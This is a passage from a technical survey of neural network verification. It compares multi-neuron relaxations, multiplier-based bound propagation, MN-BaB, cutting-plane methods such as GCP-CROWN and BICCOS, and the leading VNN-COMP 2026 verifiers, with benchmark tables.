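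| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 399 |

On 9x200, OptC2V verified 72% more images than the triangle LP and took 22% longer. On ConvBig, it verified 4% more images and took four times as long, probably because training had already made most of that network easy to verify.

FastC2V has two inequalities per neuron and the triangle LP has three, yet FastC2V verified more images on six of the seven networks and was about 50 times faster on 9x200. This partly supports the claim about fewer constraints, but only because FastC2V's constraints are well chosen. DeepPoly also has two per neuron, and it verified the fewest images on every network.

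### Skipping groups

With joint constraints, the verifier can save work earlier by not computing the constraints for some groups of neurons. *Boosting Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification*, which introduced FaGMR, motivates this with an example of three neurons whose inputs lie in [−1, 1], [−2, 2], and [−1, 1]. The neurons form three groups of two, and according to the paper, the constraints of the first group follow from those of the other two.

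The octahedral inequalities in this example only describe boxes, over which joint relaxation adds nothing to the triangles, so all three groups are redundant if the LP contains the triangle rows. (The constraints printed with the example cannot be right for a ReLU, because they limit y2 to 1 although x2 can reach 2. The conclusion still holds for the exact hulls.)

FaGMR's volume estimates stand in for an exact test of redundancy, which would require computing the hulls first. For a group of k neurons, it calculates two limits on the volume of the hull:

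- The lower limit is the product of the ranges of all the inputs and outputs, divided by (2k)!.
- The upper limit is the volume of the input polytope multiplied by the ranges of the outputs.

For each neuron, FaGMR goes through the candidate groups that contain it. It drops a candidate whose lower limit is at least as large as the upper limit of a group already selected. If a candidate's upper limit is no larger than the lower limit of a selected group, the candidate replaces all the groups selected so far for that neuron. Otherwise, FaGMR adds the candidate to the selected groups.

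For a box, the two limits differ by a factor of 24 with groups of two and 720 with groups of three, so FaGMR drops a group only when its neurons have much wider ranges than those in the alternative groups. In the example above, the limits are about 0.67 and 16 for the two groups that contain the second neuron, and 0.17 and 4 for the remaining one. Because these intervals overlap, the rule keeps all three redundant groups.

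It still removes many groups in practice. On ResNet2b, a residual CIFAR-10 network with 11,364 neurons, the average number of groups fell from about 7,000 with PRIMA's default selection to 1,100. The average time per image fell from 408 to 199 seconds, and both tools verified 158 of 161 images.

Much of the time FaGMR saves over PRIMA is saved before the LP solver starts. On the MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons and pixel changes of up to 0.026, FaGMR spent about 3,600 seconds less than PRIMA computing constraints over the whole test set and 3,200 seconds less solving LPs. FaGMR took 350 seconds to choose the groups, compared with less than one second for PRIMA.

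### Relaxing only a few neurons jointly

Shmuel and Katz go much further with partial multi-neuron relaxation (PMNR), which selects just two or three neurons from one layer and computes joint constraints only for them.

PMNR's selection rule comes from the heuristics that verifiers use to decide which neuron to split into cases. For each neuron that could still be in more than one linear phase (active or inactive, for a ReLU), PMNR fixes the neuron in each phase in turn and quickly estimates bounds on the network's output. It combines these bounds into an average range, which is the neuron's score. It then takes the layer with the highest total score and selects the highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

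Each joint constraint combines the gaps between the selected neurons' outputs and their bounding lines, giving each gap a coefficient of −1, 0 or 1. Excluding combinations with fewer than two nonzero coefficients leaves 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations for d neurons, which is 4 for two neurons and 20 for three. PMNR uses each combination once with the upper lines and once with the lower lines, so two neurons give eight constraints.

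Only the constant in each constraint is still unknown. PMNR computes a valid constant from the existing bounds, then splits the selected neurons into their phases and computes a constant for each combination of phases, of which two ReLUs have four. The loosest of these constants is valid for every combination, and it is often tighter than the one computed without splitting. Gurobi then solves LPs that include the new constraints to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. The process can repeat up to ten times.

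Shmuel and Katz added PMNR to Marabou, an established verifier, and ran it once per query, before Marabou began splitting into cases. After each split, Marabou used DeepPoly as usual. They compared this with plain DeepPoly and with PMNR-ALL, their own version of full joint relaxation, which groups nearly all the neurons in every layer. The test used 344 robustness queries on six fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per query.

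| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | PMNR | PMNR-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| LeakyReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| LeakyReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, Sign and Max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, Bilinear and Softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| LeakyReLU and Sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| All | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The largest gain was on the network with eight layers of 100 neurons, where a few joint constraints raised the number of solved queries from 33 to 98. Full relaxation solved none of these queries because computing its constraints used up the time. But on the network with Bilinear and Softmax functions, full relaxation solved all 36 queries while PMNR solved 29, so the extra constraints helped when there was time to compute them.

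PMNR-ALL is a poor proxy for the best full relaxations because it forms groups from consecutive neurons and uses the same slow procedure as PMNR for every constraint. PRIMA computes the constraints for a group of three neurons in about a millisecond. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA to future work. PMNR also slowed down many easy queries that DeepPoly could have solved alone. The average times, 619 seconds for PMNR and 751 for DeepPoly, include only the queries each method solved, so the two averages cover different sets of queries.

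### Turning each constraint into a multiplier

An LP solver finds the best bound that the constraints imply. But a verifier doesn't always need the best bound, and it can calculate a valid one with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a verifier must compute an upper bound on some output, given the constraint that a quantity g is never negative. For any number γ ≥ 0, adding γ·g to the output cannot make it smaller, so an upper bound on "output + γ·g" is also an upper bound on the output. The verifier can then drop the constraint g ≥ 0, because its effect is already in the formula. The number γ is a Lagrange multiplier, which is the constraint's variable in the dual LP.

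In the small network, the joint constraint says that g = 2 + x1 + x2 − 2·y1 − 2·y2 is never negative. Adding γ·g to the output gives

(1 − 2γ)·(y1 + y2) + γ·(x1 + x2) + 2γ.

If γ is at most 0.5, the coefficient of y1 + y2 is nonnegative, so the verifier can replace y1 and y2 with their upper lines, 0.5·x1 + 1 and 0.5·x2 + 1. The result simplifies to 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 2 − 2γ. Since x1 + x2 = 2·z1, this equals z1 + 2 − 2γ, which is at most 3 − 2γ.

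With γ = 0, the constraint has no effect and the bound is 3, as before. With γ = 0.5, the bound is 2, the true maximum. With γ = 0.25, the bound is 2.5, which is enough to prove the property "never exceeds 2.5", so the verifier can stop there. If γ is too large, the bound is looser but still valid. For example, γ = 1.5 makes the coefficient of y1 + y2 negative, and the lower lines y1 ≥ x1 and y2 ≥ x2 then give a bound of 4.

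With many constraints, each has its own multiplier, and the same argument applies to all of them at once. No choice of multipliers can give a tighter bound than the LP with the same constraints, and the best choice matches it. To look for good multipliers, the verifier calculates how the bound changes with each one, takes a small step in the direction that improves the bound, and sets any negative multiplier to zero. Every step consists of matrix multiplications, which suit a GPU.

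The first-order LP solvers described earlier also use one multiplier per row. The verifier's version uses the network's layered structure to eliminate the variables by back-substitution, leaving only the multipliers. It also avoids the false "no solution" answers that occurred on the largest LPs in Ma and colleagues' tests. Apart from rounding errors, a poorly chosen multiplier makes the bound looser but still valid.

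### MN-BaB: PRIMA's constraints without the LP solver

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues applied this idea to PRIMA's constraints in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Their verifier, MN-BaB, goes backwards through the network as DeepPoly does. At each ReLU layer, it first adds the joint constraints with their multipliers and then replaces the outputs with their single-neuron lines. The slope of each lower line is adjustable too. If the bound is still too loose, MN-BaB splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases and gives the condition for each case, such as x ≥ 0, its own multiplier.

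The paper measures how much computation the joint constraints add and how much they save. The table covers the first 100 test images for two residual CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture. One of them, ResNet6-B, was easier to verify because of how it was trained. The rows with splitting use BaBSR, an existing rule for choosing which neuron to split.

| Network | Splitting | Joint constraints | Images verified | Average time |
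|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet6-A | No | No | 30 | 0.4 s |
| ResNet6-A | No | Yes | 39 | 13.2 s |
| ResNet6-A | Yes | No | 42 | 247 s |
| ResNet6-A | Yes | Yes | 47 | 213 s |
| ResNet6-B | No | No | 58 | 0.7 s |
| ResNet6-B | No | Yes | 61 | 4.1 s |
| ResNet6-B | Yes | No | 61 | 78 s |
| ResNet6-B | Yes | Yes | 63 | 66 s |

The joint constraints made verification of ResNet6-A 33 times slower without splitting. With splitting, they made it 14% faster and allowed five more images to be verified. Ferrari and colleagues found that the constraints reduced the number of subproblems needed to reach the same bound by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Timing only a single bound would therefore have made the constraints seem not worth adding.

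The multipliers also help choose which neuron to split. A large multiplier indicates that its constraint matters to the current bound, and one that stays at zero indicates no effect. MN-BaB adds up these effects for each neuron and splits the neuron with the highest total. Together with a correction for the computation each split needs, this rule raised the number of images verified for ResNet6-A from 47 to 55 and cut the average time to 171 seconds.

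MN-BaB did not always verify the most images. On a small convolutional MNIST network, it verified 71.0% of them, while ERAN, which combines PRIMA with a partial MILP encoding, verified 73.2%. Ferrari and colleagues note that methods based on MILP solvers do better than expected on many of the small benchmark networks.

### Cutting planes in the CROWN family

A cutting plane is a constraint that excludes some points of a relaxation but no real behaviour of the network. PRIMA's joint constraints are cutting planes that stay within one layer. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which extends CROWN's bound propagation to constraints that can connect neurons in any layers. GCP-CROWN also accepts constraints on the 0-or-1 variables from the exact MILP encoding, which record whether each ReLU is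 active. Each constraint again gets one non-negative multiplier, and any non-negative values of the multipliers give a valid bound.

The cuts come from CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, with its own case-splitting switched off. CPLEX looks for cuts on the CPU while the GPU program splits the problem and computes bounds, adding new cuts as they arrive. A new cut can start with a multiplier of zero, which leaves the bound unchanged, so the program never has to wait for the solver or restart. It handles the easiest subproblems first, which gives CPLEX time to find stronger cuts for the hard ones.

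On one network in the oval20 benchmark, the cuts reduced the average number of subproblems from about 208,000 to 2,600 and the average time from 118 to 4 seconds. The time saving looks larger than it was on a typical property. Without cuts, three of the 100 properties reached the limit of 3,600 seconds, and they account for 108 of the 118 seconds. On the harder oval21 benchmark, GCP-CROWN verified 23 of 30 properties, MN-BaB verified 10, and the best entrants in the 2021 competition verified 11. (At most 27 were true, because attacks found counterexamples to the other three.)

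On each of seven further networks, GCP-CROWN verified more images than β-CROWN, the same method without cuts, but its average time was longer on five of them. For example, on the CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, GCP-CROWN verified 48.5% of images in an average of 58 seconds, while β-CROWN verified 46.5% in 32 seconds. Zhang and colleagues took β-CROWN's figures from its original paper, so the times are only roughly comparable.

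*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) presents a later method, BICCOS, which derives cuts from subproblems that the verifier has already proved safe. For example, if the verifier has proved that no counterexample exists with neuron A active and neuron B inactive, it can add the constraint a ≤ b to all the remaining subproblems, where a and b are the two neurons' 0-or-1 variables. This constraint excludes exactly that combination. BICCOS doesn't need a MILP solver to find cuts, and it works on benchmarks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

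### What the leading verifiers do now

The annual VNN-COMP competition compares verifiers on equally priced cloud machines. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools with descriptions by their teams. The top six all ran on a machine with a GPU.

| Place | Verifier | Main way of computing bounds | LP or MILP solver |
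|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation on a GPU, with multipliers, cuts and case-splitting | Gurobi for some benchmarks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and case-splitting on a GPU | Gurobi |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, with case-splitting | None listed |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Abstraction combined with a search method from logic solvers | Gurobi for LPs |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets and zonotopes | None listed |
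| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes in batches on a GPU | None listed |

Zonotopes are symmetric polytopes that a program can pass through an affine layer with a matrix multiplication. Star sets are more flexible, but they include linear constraints, so finding their exact range in a given direction requires solving an LP. The descriptions of n2v and nnenum, two lower-placed tools that use star sets, list the open-source LP solvers HiGHS and GLPK.

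The winner, α,β-CROWN, includes both GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. For smaller networks, it also passes an exact encoding to a MILP solver after tightening the neuron bounds by bound propagation. Vibecheck also uses a MILP solver, among other techniques. The leading tools therefore still use LP and MILP solvers, but the winner no longer relies on them for most of its bounds.

This depends partly on hardware. The FaGMR paper ran α,β-CROWN on a CPU, with a limit of 300 seconds per problem and adversarial attacks switched off. FaGMR, which used joint constraints and Gurobi, verified 47% more problems on average than α,β-CROWN. Without a GPU, α,β-CROWN loses much of the speed that lets it make up for looser bounds by solving many more subproblems.

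### The cost of a constraint without an LP solver

To use a constraint, these methods multiply its coefficients by its multiplier and add the results to the running formula. A joint constraint on three neurons has at most six coefficients, so it adds about six multiplications to each backward pass and about as many to update the multiplier. The work grows in proportion to the number of nonzero coefficients. These methods don't factorise a matrix, so they avoid fill-in, and constraints that are tight at the same corner don't cause wasted pivots.

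Memory can be a tighter limit. In the earlier example of a layer with 2,600 joint constraints, suppose the next layer has 200 neurons and the verifier must compute a lower and an upper bound for each. If each of the 400 bounds has its own multipliers, the joint constraints alone need 1.04 million multipliers. MN-BaB shares one set among all the lower bounds in a layer and another among all the upper bounds, which reduces the number to 5,200. The bounds are still valid, but looser, because the shared multipliers are not optimized for each neuron separately. Fitting multipliers to each subproblem also takes more memory, because a GPU processes many subproblems at once.

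Using fewer constraints therefore still helps, but it shortens each pass at most in proportion to the number removed. Each constraint removed leaves the verifier one fewer multiplier to adjust, but if the constraint was useful, the verifier can have many more subproblems to solve. MN-BaB's 33-fold slowdown without splitting is much larger than a proportional increase would explain. The extra time probably includes computing PRIMA's constraints and running the many passes needed to find good multipliers, and only part of it would shrink with fewer constraints.
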